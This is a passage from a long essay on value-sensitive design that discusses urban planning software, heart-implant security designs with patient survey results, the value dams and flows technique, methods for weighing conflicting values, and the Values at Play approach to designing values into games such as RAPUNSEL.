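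The agreement Jacobs and Huldtgren count on is most likely in professions that have already built up shared judgements, as medicine has. Urban planning has fewer of these. A utilitarian and a defender of strong property rights may both accept that residents deserve respect and still disagree completely about the limit on urban growth, because their theories differ on that question. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people rank and specify the same principles differently, and that it is unclear how to justify choosing one version over another. They also let each team choose its own theory. Naming the theory helps by making the team's reasoning easier to criticise, but opponents of the theory may reasonably ask why it should govern a public system.

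In a dissertation on value-oriented technology design, Bednar found that ethical perspectives helped participants think creatively about values and identify possible harms. But the participants remained optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves. These findings support using several ethical perspectives together, but they also suggest that a team can analyse the ethics well without letting the analysis affect its decision.

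### Capabilities

Some authors have gone further and specified the theory. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, builds on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health and emotions, that everyone ought to have in order to live with dignity. Unlike the 13 values, her list comes with an argument about what people are owed, whether or not they ask for it. It also focuses on what people can do with a resource. For example, a bus stop half a mile away improves access to work for most residents but not for someone who cannot walk that far.

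If UrbanSim's team had adopted this approach, it would probably have built indicators for health and mobility first and shown them to every user, instead of letting users choose. That would have protected people whose needs nobody else at the meeting thought to look up. But the team would have had to give up its promise not to favour any stakeholder's values in advance, and people who reject Nussbaum's theory could fairly have complained that a publicly funded tool was based on it.

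Maocheia-Ricci and Law found little applied work of this kind beyond their own and a project on turning farm waste into products such as biofuel. They propose that designers choose a political philosophy to suit the community they work with. For older or disabled people, for example, they would use Eva Kittay's argument that justice includes care for people who are dependent and support for those who care for them. This approach is attractive for a project with one fairly well-defined community, but UrbanSim had to serve a whole region where people disagreed about political philosophy as well as roads.

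### A fair procedure

People who cannot agree on a theory may still accept a decision they reached fairly. Yetim bases this approach on the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, according to which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. Yetim would have stakeholders sort their questions into three types. Pragmatic questions concern the best means to an agreed goal, ethical questions concern what is good for a particular person or community, and moral questions concern what is equally good for everybody. Moral reasons take precedence over the others. In the dispute about the suburb, homeowners could explain what the character of their neighbourhood meant to them, but they would also have to justify to the people who wanted to live in flats why flats should be excluded.

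Yetim points out that UrbanSim's designers had already drawn on Habermas when they worked on the indicators, but they applied his ideas to the public debate the system would inform, not to their own design meetings. To correct this, Yetim recommends a set of 12 questions by the systems theorist Werner Ulrich, such as who the decision-maker is and who ought to be, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. A small group can work through them in half a day, while larger projects would need a series of interviews and workshops. Yetim also wants the finished software to include features that let people challenge it while they use it.

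A fully free discussion would require unlimited time, complete information and no pressure on anyone, so real discussions can only approximate it. Somebody must also decide where to stop inviting people. A new road, for example, affects commuters from the next county, and its emissions affect everyone. Yetim admits that Ulrich's questions reveal such decisions without settling them, and leaves the final choice to established institutions. The procedure is also not morally neutral, because it assumes that everyone's interests count equally and that people should give way to the better argument.

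In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) combine capabilities with a procedure. They argue that an ethical analysis needs an accepted way to bring people's values together, justify the result and turn it into a binding decision. Such a combination could protect a few basic entitlements and let people argue about the rest, which would suit UrbanSim better than either repair alone. It would also take the most work, since a team would have to both defend a theory and organise meetings.

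### Binding government decisions

UrbanSim is only advisory, and elected officials can ignore it. The lack of an agreed authority matters more when a government builds its choice of values into a system that acts directly on people. *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures* (Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that let public bodies combine their records. A city might link transport and environmental data to run a low-emission zone, which could clean the air but also expose some groups to more surveillance than others. Once the system is running, its technical rules determine who can see which data and who is responsible for mistakes, and these rules are hard to change.

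Van de Wal and colleagues give three reasons why value-sensitive design cannot justify the decision to switch such a system on. The method has no ethical commitment that determines when a value creates a binding obligation. It relies on what stakeholders endorse, which does not establish that one value should prevail over another. And it has no set way to resolve conflicts between values. An official who followed the method carefully could therefore list the values at stake in the low-emission zone and still be unable to say why clean air should outweigh privacy. Van de Wal and colleagues think the method is necessary for finding the values but was never meant to authorise a government's decision, so they do not regard this as a defect.

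Van de Wal and colleagues base their conclusion on a review of 14 papers, including those by Manders-Huits and by Jacobs and Huldtgren, so it extends the earlier criticisms to a new setting but does not confirm them independently. They did not follow a government project to see whether officials got stuck where they predict. The distinction between advising and deciding is still useful. A council that votes on a railway after consulting UrbanSim has to defend its choice in public and can lose the next election over it, whereas a rule inside a data system may never come to a vote. Van de Wal and colleagues want governments to adopt explicit standards for justifying such systems before the systems start running, but leave the content of those standards to future research.

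## Wireless heart implants and the choice between competing values

UrbanSim's designers could leave many conflicts to the public, because residents who disagreed could look at different indicators. Designers of a heart implant cannot do that, because the implant must either carry out or ignore a command from a stranger's equipment.

Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators treat abnormal heart rhythms, which can be fatal in patients who need a defibrillator. Doctors adjust the implants with a device called a programmer. By 2010, newer implants could communicate by radio over two to five metres. This range let surgical staff keep the programmer away from the sterile area and let an implant send reports to the patient's doctor through a home monitor.

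The radio link creates a value tension between security and safety. An implant that accepts commands only from the patient's own clinic is harder for anyone else to tamper with. But if the patient needs an emergency operation at another hospital, staff there must first turn off an implanted defibrillator because it may shock the patient during surgery, and the restriction would prevent them from doing so. Security and safety both protect the patient, so designers cannot resolve the tension by deciding whose interests come first.

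### What patients thought of eight designs

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked patients about possible ways to protect the implants. They recruited the patients at a hospital clinic in Boston and held 17 interviews, but dropped four that were incomplete or in which the questions had varied. Of the remaining 13 patients, nine had pacemakers and four had defibrillators. On average, they were 68 years old and had lived with an implant for almost eight years.

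The interviewer showed each patient rough mock-ups of eight designs, discussed the good and bad points of each, and then asked which ones the patient liked, disliked and would choose. The researchers could classify the answers of 11 patients.

| Design | How it would work | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | The implant's password is engraved on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
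| Visible tattoo | The password is a barcode on the skin | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | The barcode shows only under a black light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain wristband | The implant is locked while the patient wears the band and open to any programmer when it is off | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wristband with alarms | The same, but it also warns of strong magnets and calls an ambulance in a cardiac emergency | 5 | 3 | 3 |
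| Wristband with an extra of the patient's choice | The same as the plain band, with a watch or pedometer, for example | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-opening implant | The implant detects a likely emergency and unlocks itself | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Contact device | Medical staff hold a device against the patient's body to gain access | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers did not think all eight ideas were good. They expected patients to reject the visible tattoo, as six of the 11 did, but included it because security specialists kept suggesting it at conferences.

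The most popular design, the wristband with alarms, controls access the same way as the plain wristband, which nobody liked. These patients apparently wanted the alarms and the emergency call, so the design's popularity is weak evidence of how they would balance security against emergency access.

Their reasons covered many more values than those two. On safety, patients worried that a hospital might not have the right scanner, black light or contact device, and some wanted a way to override the self-opening implant by hand. Others objected strongly to that implant because it would unlock without telling them, which is a matter of autonomy. Some liked the contact device because a conscious patient would know that someone was using it and could implicitly consent.

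Bracelets and wristbands would also compromise privacy by revealing the wearer's heart condition to strangers. Many patients found the wristbands ugly. One said the bracelet would make them "feel like an invalid". Another had nothing against tattoos in principle but thought a visible one would give people the wrong impression of her. A Jewish patient said that "a tattoo on the arm to me means a concentration camp".

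Engineers had recognised the conflict between security and emergency access before anyone interviewed a patient, but they were less likely to foresee what it would be like to live with their solutions. The plain wristband handles the conflict because staff can take it off an unconscious patient, but someone who feels well has to keep it charged and wear this sign of illness every day.

Ten of 12 patients said they were not concerned that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, and seven of ten were not concerned that emergency staff might be unable to change them. Yet seven of nine agreed that something should be done to protect future implants. Denning and colleagues considered the risk to patients low at the time, but thought it could grow as implants communicated over longer distances. Patients are the best judges of whether a wristband would embarrass them, but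 their answers can't show how likely an attack is. A group of 13 from one clinic is also too small to show how common any of these objections are.

### How value dams and flows works

Denning and colleagues adapted a technique called value dams and flows to choose among the designs. A dam is a feature or policy that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if only a few, and a flow is one that many welcome. Value-sensitive design has few explicit procedures like this for handling value tensions, and published projects rarely report using any.

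Jessica Miller, Friedman, Gavin Jancke and Brian Gill introduced the technique in 2007, in their study of the code-sharing system at a large software company. They surveyed employees about possible features and policies. Logging each person's searches was a dam, because employees raised privacy objections. Reporting how often people used each contribution, and how users ranked it, was a flow, because employees wanted to know what happened to their work. The team decided to report usage and rank the content, but not to record who searched. It could satisfy both the objections and the wishes because they concerned different data. This would have been harder if employees had wanted to know which colleagues were searching for their code.

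A team using the technique lists possible features and asks stakeholders which they strongly oppose and which they would welcome. It sets a threshold for opposition and removes every feature that reaches it, however popular the feature is with everyone else. It then favours the remaining features that most people like. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10% for dams, but they call how to choose a suitable figure an open research question. For flows, they specify only "a good percentage".

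Setting the first threshold so low makes practical sense because a few determined opponents can keep a system from being widely adopted, and a code library is less useful to everyone if some of the best programmers refuse to contribute. This reason is weaker for a product that people cannot easily refuse.

The following example uses invented numbers. A manufacturer asks 100 patients about four ways to protect an implant and can build only one of them.

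| Design (invented figures) | Strongly oppose | Welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband | 12 | 60 |
| Self-opening implant | 8 | 48 |
| Contact device | 2 | 30 |
| Visible tattoo | 40 | 15 |

With a threshold of 7%, only the contact device qualifies, so the manufacturer builds the design that 30 patients welcome. With a threshold of 10%, the self-opening implant also qualifies, and the manufacturer chooses it because 48 patients welcome it. With a threshold of 15%, the manufacturer chooses the wristband, which 60 patients welcome. The patients' opinions are the same in all three cases, and thresholds of 7% and 10% are both within the range that researchers have used.

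Chance could also change the result. If 8% of all patients would strongly oppose the self-opening implant, one sample of 100 might easily include five of them and another eleven. A team should therefore choose its threshold before it sees the answers, and check whether a slightly different threshold would lead to another design. If it would, the survey results are not enough to choose a design, and someone has to argue for one on other grounds.

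### Offering patients a choice

In the real study, each of the 11 patients was 9% of the group, so a 10% threshold would have ruled out any design that two or more people disliked. Only the contact device would have passed, and only three patients liked it. The researchers also recorded whether patients disliked a design but not how strongly, which matters because the technique is meant to protect people with strong objections.

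Denning and colleagues instead looked for a set of designs that each patient could choose from. They began with the contact device because nobody disliked it, then added the wristband with alarms because it was the most popular. Seven of the 11 patients liked at least one of the two.

The ultraviolet tattoo was a better third design than the self-opening implant, although its overall ratings were slightly worse. The self-opening implant appealed largely to the same people as the contact device, while the two patients who liked the tattoo liked neither of the designs already in the set. Adding the tattoo gave nine of the 11 patients something they liked. The other two liked none of the eight designs.

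This is a sensible change to the technique, because an objection to wearing a wristband matters much less if nobody has to wear one. But offering a choice has drawbacks, some of which affect people other than the patient. In an emergency, staff would have to work out which system a patient had and find the right equipment, and even a short delay can be dangerous. Hospitals would have to buy and maintain equipment for all three systems and train staff to use it. Manufacturers would have to pay for regulatory approval, and some patients would find the decision stressful. Denning and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, but their ratings do not include them. Offering several designs could suit patients better in daily life while worsening emergency access, which was half of the original problem.

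### Weighing values on one scale

With dams and flows, designers don't have to decide how much self-image is worth relative to safety. Each patient weighs the two privately, and the designers only count the answers. Ibo van de Poel discusses several other ways to deal with conflicting values, which make different assumptions about whether the values can be compared.

The most familiar method is to score each option on each value, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Van de Poel's slides for KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, give an example of conflicting values in which making an AI system's decisions easier to explain may intrude on people's privacy.

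| Option | Privacy score (weight 3) | Explainability score (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Option A wins, but only if the values share a unit, because the weights make a three-point gain in explainability exactly offset a two-point loss in privacy. The size of the gaps between scores must also be meaningful. If the scores only rank the options, the designers could just as well give C's explainability a 6, since it would still rank first, and C would then win with 18 points. Van de Poel warns that the outcome depends on such arbitrary choices, and that a calculation is not necessarily more objective than other methods.

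The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general rule can combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking and still meet a few modest conditions. For instance, no single person may dictate the result, and the order of two options may not depend on whether a third is available. The theorem also applies when each ranking orders the options by how well they serve one value, instead of by one person's preferences. A design team with only these rankings can still solve a particular case, as when one design is best on every value, but to have a procedure that works for all cases, it must get more information or give up one of the conditions.

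Cost-benefit analysis supplies the extra information by expressing every value in money. Researchers may ask people how much they would pay to preserve a piece of countryside, but people usually name a higher figure when asked how much they would accept to give it up, so it is unclear which figure measures its value. Some values may be impossible to price. A person who would betray a friend for a large enough sum arguably does not understand friendship. It would be similarly odd to ask the Jewish patient how much money would make the tattoo acceptable, though a manufacturer can reasonably put a price on a longer-lasting battery.

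Some designs can be compared even without a common unit. Most people would agree that a contact device is better than a visible tattoo for a patient who finds tattoos horrifying, even though nobody can measure horror and convenience on one scale. The choice is harder when each design is clearly better in one respect and neither seems better overall. Some philosophers say that two such designs are "on a par" rather than equal. If they were equal, a tiny improvement to one, such as a slightly lighter wristband, should settle the choice, but often it does not.

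### Minimum levels, redesign and argument

Designers can also set a minimum level for each value and reject any option that falls short on any of them. If the AI system must score at least 3 on both privacy and explainability, only option B passes, although it came last in the weighted total. This method does not require a common unit, but designers have to justify each minimum, and they may end up with several acceptable options or none.

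Van de Poel's example is the search for a new refrigerator coolant in the 1990s, after governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Engineers wanted a coolant that was not toxic, did not burn and did not stay in the atmosphere for long. The last two aims conflicted, because adding hydrogen atoms to the molecule shortened its life in the atmosphere but made it more flammable. Two engineers effectively set minimum standards for all three properties, and of the main candidates only HFC-134a met them. Environmental groups objected that the environmental standard was too lenient, since the coolant contributed heavily to global warming.

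A third approach is to redesign the technology to reduce the conflict. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the south-west. That would have protected people but destroyed a valuable tidal habitat. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open unless a flood threatened. The plain wristband works in much the same way, keeping the implant locked in ordinary life and letting staff open it in an emergency. Redesign lets people avoid comparing values, but it requires a technical solution, and the new design often conflicts with other values, as the wristband did with privacy and appearance.

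Finally, people can reason about what the values mean and which should prevail. The simplest argument is that one value "trumps" another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* credits this idea to James Griffin and explains that any amount of the first value is worth more than any amount of the second. If safety trumped self-image, a tiny improvement in a patient's chances of survival would justify a tattoo that the patient found degrading. Few people would accept that, so designers usually need a more specific argument.

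Designers can ask why a value matters in a particular case. The refrigerator industry had taken safety to mean that the coolant must not burn, but households need a refrigerator that does not explode. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant in a design with a low risk of explosion. A German testing institute approved it, and other European manufacturers followed. The new definition was an improvement because it was closer to the reason for caring about safety. Designers can also abuse this approach by redefining an inconvenient value until nothing conflicts with it. For example, an implant manufacturer could define "emergency access" as access at the patient's usual hospital, which would leave the problem unsolved for emergencies elsewhere.

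### Minorities, absent people and rights

The dams and flows method protects a minority with strong objections better than a majority vote does, but only if the minority is large enough. In Boston, several patients associated the tattoos with concentration camps. At a clinic where only three patients in 100 felt that way and nobody else minded, objections to the tattoo would not have reached even a 7% threshold, though they would have been just as serious for those three patients.

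A low threshold also lets a few people block a design for bad reasons, so Manders-Huits's objection to relying on surveys applies here too. Designers need to ask for reasons as well as ratings, as Denning and colleagues did.

The result also depends on who is surveyed. Friedman and colleagues mention a project that used dams and flows to identify when a phone safety application for teenagers should not collect certain data and pass them to parents. If such a team surveyed 90 parents and ten teenagers, and six teenagers but no parents strongly opposed location tracking, strong opposition would be 60% among the teenagers but only 6% overall. A team that pooled the answers would find no dam. Counting each group separately would fix that, but the team would still have to decide which groups to count.

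A survey may leave out some of the people with the most at stake. Emergency staff did not rate the eight designs, though they would have to gain access to the implant when a patient's life was at risk. Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, later returned to the security of heart implants and held workshops with medical providers. Weighted scoring has a similar weakness, since people who are left out have no say in the weights.

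Methods that add up scores or preferences can let a large enough benefit to others outweigh one person's rights, so minimum levels protect rights better. Van de Poel recommends that designers first use clear moral obligations to set minimum levels, then look for new designs that do better on the conflicting values, and only then trade one value against another among the designs that remain. For heart implants, the first step might require that any emergency department can gain access quickly and that no patient has to accept a mark on the body. This would rule out a design that locked out emergency doctors, however many patients liked it. Patients' preferences could then decide between the remaining designs, such as a contact device and a wristband.

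## RAPUNSEL and the design of values into games

A game controls its users much less than a heart implant does, because players can skip the story, exploit a loophole or stop playing. Mary Flanagan, a game designer, and Helen Nissenbaum still hold that games carry values and that designers can choose which ones. They began a research project called Values at Play in 2005, according to *Values at Play Research*, a page by Flanagan's laboratory, Tiltfactor. They worked out much of their method on RAPUNSEL, a networked game for teaching middle-school girls to program in Java.

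In RAPUNSEL, players write code to make their characters perform increasingly complex dance routines. The designers believed that few women entered computing partly because of how technical subjects were taught. They initially hypothesized that adolescent girls might learn programming more easily in a social setting, and many girls already spent their free time in online games. Flanagan and Perlin report in *RAPUNSEL & CREOL*, a talk summary, that girls from local computer clubhouses worked with the team as design partners.

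### Where the game's values came from

*New Design Methods for Activist Gaming* (Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum, 2005) divides the work into three activities. In discovery, a team lists the values that matter to its project. In translation, it turns those values into features. In verification, it checks whether the features support the values as intended. Flanagan and Nissenbaum later renamed translation "implementation" in *Values at Play in Digital Games* (2014). The team returns to all three activities throughout the project, because work on one feature may raise a value that nobody had considered.

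Some of RAPUNSEL's values were in its funding proposal, where the team promised "to address gender inequities" by teaching disadvantaged girls to program. Others came from the designers, who added diversity while building prototypes to explore technical questions. The players also had their own values, and the team relied heavily on prototypes to learn them, because what people say in a focus group does not always match what they do when they try a product.

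Flanagan and colleagues also describe collateral values, which come up only when designers have to choose between versions of a feature. When RAPUNSEL needed a reward system, for example, the designers chose one that would encourage cooperation. This category is useful because it explains why even a careful list of values drawn up at the start will be incomplete.

### Turning cooperation into a scoring rule

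To support cooperation, the team gave players virtual notebooks in which they could write and collect pieces of code. Players could share this code and solve a problem together, but the notebooks gave them no reason to, so the team added a scoring rule. A girl who wrote the code for a spin, for example, would earn points for writing it, several more each time another player looked at it, and many more when someone borrowed it for a dance. In Van de Poel's hierarchy, cooperation is the value, a norm might be that players should gain by helping one another, and the points are the requirement.

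The rule also dealt with a possible conflict between cooperation and authorship, another of the project's values. If only original code earned points, the girl would do best to keep her spin to herself, but players who earned points just for passing code around would have little reason to write any. Under the rule, an author benefits when others use her work, so she has a reason both to write and to share. Flanagan and colleagues do not present the rule as the solution to a conflict, but it fits their idea of "dissolving" one, which means finding that two values are compatible and that only the design requirements they seemed to impose were in conflict.

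The project's main aim, helping girls as a group, created another conflict. Designers need some idea of what girls like, and that idea can easily become a stereotype. Flanagan (2005), in *Troubling 'Games for Girls'*, calls this a thorny issue and looks for ways to support several styles of play. The team settled the conflict by giving the game contrasting goals, including competition and social recognition, so that a girl who wanted to win and one who wanted others to admire her dancing could both enjoy it. Competition might have discouraged players from helping their rivals, but the scoring rule reduces that problem because a player also gains when a rival borrows her code.

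When redesign could not remove a conflict, the people who disagreed had to compromise or agree on which value mattered more. The team debated whether characters should be human, whether their bodies should be sexualised or neutral, whether players should control them completely, and whether to show the world through a character's eyes. The 2005 paper lists these debates but not their outcomes. The outcome of the debate about bodies would be especially useful to know, because if the girls had preferred glamorous characters and the designers had found them demeaning, the team would have had to decide whose values came first, and the method has no rule for that. Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum acknowledge in *Values at play* (2005) that many designers struggle to balance their own values with those of users, other stakeholders and the surrounding culture.

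### Checking the result

For verification, Flanagan and colleagues suggest tests within the team, usability studies, interviews, surveys and automated software tests. Designers have to check that a feature supports the intended value and has not undermined one they built in earlier. RAPUNSEL's team did this mainly by testing and revising prototypes in short cycles.

The paper does not report what the tests found, such as how often girls borrowed code or whether they thought of it as helping one another, so it documents an intended value and a feature designed to support it, but not the feature's effect. Counting shared code would not have been enough to establish that effect, because two friends could open each other's notebooks repeatedly to collect points without reading any code, and the game's records would still show a lot of cooperation.

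### Which parts of a game carry values

In the description of their book, Flanagan and Nissenbaum apply their view of unintended values to all games, citing justice and greed as examples. The project traces that view partly to Winner's essay on the Long Island bridges. *Grow-A-Game* (Belman, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2011) repeats as fact that people could reach some of the beaches only by parkway. The argument about games does not depend on that story, because anyone can inspect a game's rules.

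Belman and colleagues used student designs to identify 11 game elements that typically involve values: the premise, the characters, the story, the actions players can take, the tools and resources they have, the choices they can make, the rules for dealing with other characters or players, the rules for dealing with the environment, the reward structure, the strategies that work, and the scoring. The 2014 book extends the list to 15. The table gives examples from the project's papers, including some that students suggested in class.

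| Element | Example | Value at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | In Layoff, the player is a company's management and cuts jobs by lining up three matching workers | Respect for workers, whom the company replaces like parts |
| Characters | The man in Gears of War wears armour from head to toe, while Lara Croft faces similar dangers in Tomb Raider in shorts and a tank top | Gender equity |
| Story and actions | Sonic the Hedgehog frees captive animals at the end of a level, after smashing robots and collecting rings all the way through it | Compassion, which the story supports more than the actions do |
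| Rules for the environment | Players of Command & Conquer use up natural resources and have no way to replace them | Sustainability |
| Rules for other players | In Asheron's Call, mentors receive a share of the experience points their pupils earn | Generosity |

The Sonic example came from a student who had always thought of the series as compassionate. Her class persuaded her that the compassion was mostly in the story, and that it motivated the player to do rather different things. A designer who wants to promote peace has the same problem if the hero achieves peace by shooting everyone who threatens it.

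Changing one rule can change the value a game expresses. *Exploring the Creative Potential of Values Conscious Design* (Belman and Flanagan, 2010) describes *September 12*, a game by Gonzalo Frasca in which the player looks down on a market in what appears to be a Middle Eastern city. Armed figures, presumably terrorists, walk among the shoppers. The player can fire missiles at them, but the missiles are slow and usually kill bystanders instead. People nearby mourn the dead, and some mourners become terrorists. Firing therefore creates more terrorists than it kills, and the player can't win by bombing.

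If Frasca removed only the rule that turns mourners into terrorists, missiles would still kill bystanders in the market, but a patient player could eventually kill every terrorist. The game would then present bombing as terrible but effective, whereas the published version presents it as self-defeating. Someone who supports such bombing could accept the altered game as a fair picture of a hard choice.

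Rewards can also change the value they were meant to encourage. In World of Warcraft, experienced players often give weaker players equipment they have outgrown. The game does not reward them for it, though they may gain friends and a good reputation. Asheron's Call does reward mentors, and the project's advisers wondered whether that still counts as generosity or makes friendship more like a business deal. They thought a study comparing several games would be worthwhile. In RAPUNSEL, too, a girl who shares her code may be thinking only of her score. That matters more if the aim is for girls to care about helping than if it is for them to learn from one another's programs.

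### Grow-A-Game and the teaching programme

The project developed a deck of cards, Grow-A-Game, to help designers come up with such rules. Each card names a value, an action such as nurturing or building, an existing game, or a social problem. Players draw cards from two or more of these categories and try to design a game that fits them all. Abbott (2008), in *GLS*, describes a workshop where one group redesigned Monopoly for empathy. Certain dice rolls made players exchange places, property and money, and the aim changed from bankrupting the other players to keeping everyone in the game for as long as possible.

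The team took most of the values from moral philosophy and from founding documents of liberal democracies, such as the US Constitution. Belman and colleagues acknowledge that some of these values reflect particular cultures. They included blank cards so that people could add their own values, which partly addresses critics' complaint about Friedman's list of 13.

The cards are part of a four-week teaching unit that instructors can add to an ordinary course on game design. Belman, Flanagan and Nissenbaum describe the unit in *Instructional Methods and Curricula for “Values Conscious Design”*. Students analyse games they know, record a clip that illustrates a value, draw cards to generate an idea, build a paper prototype and criticise one another's work. Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California and several other universities have used the unit.

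Its best-known product is probably Hush, by the Southern California students Jamie Antonisse and Devon Johnson, who had drawn "empathy" and "singing". The player is a Tutsi mother hiding with her baby during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and sings a lullaby by typing it in the right rhythm. If the player falters, the baby cries and soldiers may find them. The action supports empathy because the player has to soothe the child to survive.

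Belman and Flanagan evaluated one undergraduate course with a two-hour focus group and an analysis of the participants' design documents. The six participants were volunteers whom their teacher considered among the most engaged in the class. They found it hard to make a game that was both fun and faithful to its values, and they kept slipping back into familiar kinds of game. Two of them had worked on separate games about racial conflict at a school in Louisiana. One recalled that his game began as a mass brawl between Black and white students. He replaced the brawl with a story in which the player is an impartial investigator trying to understand the conflict. Another student gave his hero a solar-powered weapon that cleared pollution and recharged faster as the sky cleared, but the game still ended in a rooftop fight with a company's chief executive.

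Students outside the group had more trouble. Some made games that supported a value in one feature and violated it in another, and others lost sight of the value altogether. Belman and Flanagan say that the six do not represent the class. The study also did not compare the students with others who took an ordinary course, so it cannot show that the unit made anyone a better designer. *G4C2008* (2008), notes on a talk by Flanagan, mentions that the team also measured changes in designers' attitudes with a questionnaire but gives no figures. The evidence supports using the cards to start a discussion or generate ideas, and the teachers' enthusiasm suggests that the cards work well for this.

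### How the method differs from Friedman's

Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge a debt to value-sensitive design. Discovery covers much of what Friedman includes in a conceptual investigation. The values in a project's definition roughly match what value-sensitive design calls explicitly supported values, and both methods consider designers' and users' values separately. Flanagan, Howe and colleagues (2008) point out in *Embodying Values in Technology* that software designers once overlooked usability and even safety, which is a good reason not to dismiss values as optional.

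Values at Play adds collateral values, a vocabulary for the parts of a game and a practical way to generate ideas, but it pays less attention than Friedman's method to indirect stakeholders. The 2005 account includes designers and users as sources of values. It has no separate place for people such as the boys in the same school, who might fairly ask why the new programming game is not for them. A team using Friedman's method would be expected to consider those boys from the start.

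The methods also differ in how they use evidence about people. In an empirical investigation before RAPUNSEL existed, researchers could have asked girls whether they cared more about winning or being admired. Verification instead tests whether a feature the designers have built supports a value they have named. Friedman's team did something similar with the Mozilla sidebar, but in Friedman's method this is one of many possible uses of an empirical investigation. A team is less likely to forget verification when it is a separate step. The weakness is that Flanagan and colleagues also accept tests within the design team, whose members already know what the feature is supposed to express.

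### Sicart's objection

Miguel Sicart, a game researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks designers are wrong to look for values in rules. In *Against Procedurality* (2011), he mainly criticises Ian Bogost's theory of procedural rhetoric, which holds that games make arguments through their rules and that players grasp these arguments by working out how the rules operate. He also finds traces of this view in Flanagan's 2009 book *Critical Play*, though he considers it peripheral to the theory.

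Sicart argues that a game's meaning arises in the way people play it. Players negotiate rules, drop some and invent others, bring their own politics and morals to the game, and often treat it as an excuse to spend time together. If the meaning were in the rules, he argues, people who failed to find it would be playing wrongly. He thinks the role of players is easiest to overlook in single-player puzzle games, which leave little room for anything unexpected. His argument should apply most strongly to multiplayer games like RAPUNSEL.

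Sicart also asks why designers need to explain their games if the rules contain the meaning. Rod Humble made The Marriage to explain something about marriage through rules alone, yet he published an explanation of the rules and what they meant. Jason Rohrer did much the same for Passage. The same question applies to September 12, because Frasca begins it with a text that tells players they can neither win nor lose, and a player who understands the message may have got it from that text.

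He also has a moral objection, which draws on Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, philosophers who criticised modern society for turning reason into a mere instrument. He complains that "instrumental play" makes people carry out a purpose someone else has chosen, so that they express the designer's ideas instead of their own. RAPUNSEL is fairly clearly instrumental in this sense, since its designers wanted girls to dance in order to learn Java.

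The project's own observations support part of what Sicart says. When one student tested a game on three players, only one interpreted it as the designers had intended. Layoff works like the puzzle game Bejeweled, with workers in place of gems, and each worker has a short biography. Its designers hoped players would feel empathy for people losing their jobs. Although all the players had the same rules, many read the biographies and hesitated over whom to dismiss, while others ignored them and simply matched tiles.

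### A reply to Sicart

Flanagan and Nissenbaum can accept these observations, because their method does not require rules to fix a game's meaning. They warn in their course materials that no two people are likely to experience the same values in a game. In response to the student's test, Belman and colleagues say that designers can narrow the range of likely interpretations by trying a game on many different people and revising it. The players who hesitated in Layoff could do so only because someone had written the biographies, since players don't worry about removing a gem. Zhou, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *On the Maintenance of Meaning*, suggest that meaning in games depends on context and on what is salient, which would help explain why the same biography affected one player and not another.

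Designers can also leave room for players to do things their own way. RAPUNSEL's team listed subversion among its values, and the girls wrote the code for their own dances. In reply to Sicart, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that structured games let people design, record and pass on forms of activity. That works only if players follow the rules most of the time, since a group that ignores them is doing a different activity, even if its members enjoy it.

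This reply is convincing against the claim that rules have little to do with a game's values, but Sicart doesn't quite make that claim. He accepts that objects can have embedded values as long as people supply the politics, and he wants every analysis of rules to come with an analysis of play. The reply also brings Values at Play close to Friedman's interactional position, since it leaves much to the players. Designers must therefore test with players, because they can't confirm a value by reading their own rules. The moral objection is harder to answer, since testing a game until most people understand it as intended is the kind of control Sicart dislikes. A teaching game probably needs some of that control, because a girl who enjoyed the dancing but never learned to program would not have received what the project promised her.

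RAPUNSEL could have provided a good test of the disagreement. Researchers would give similar groups of girls a version either with or without points for borrowed code, without explaining the game's purpose. They would watch the girls play and then ask them what the game was about. Flanagan and Nissenbaum would have strong support if girls in many different schools shared more code under the scoring rule and described the game as one about helping. Sicart would have the better case if groups with the same rule differed more from one another than the two versions did, or if some groups treated borrowing as help and others as a way to trade points. The researchers would have to ask the players how they saw borrowing, because the game would record the same number of borrowed dances either way.

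## Experiments on whether such games change their players

The published accounts of RAPUNSEL do not report whether the game changed the girls who played it, but Flanagan's laboratory later ran randomised experiments on other games. In *A psychologically “embedded” approach to designing games for prosocial causes* (Kaufman and Flanagan, 2015), Flanagan and the social psychologist Geoff Kaufman tested two party card games. They also tested a game about vaccination. Their experiments compare players' attitudes with those of similar people who had not played, or had played something else, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim that a design changes what people think.

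### Awkward Moment

In Awkward Moment, each player holds five cards with reactions such as "Talk it out" or "Scream your head off". One player turns over a card describing an awkward moment, each of the others offers a reaction, and the player who turned over the card picks the best. Many of the moments are just embarrassing, such as sitting on ketchup, but some involve prejudice, such as a shop selling girls' T-shirts that read "Math is hard". The designers wanted the game to weaken stereotypes about girls in science and mathematics.

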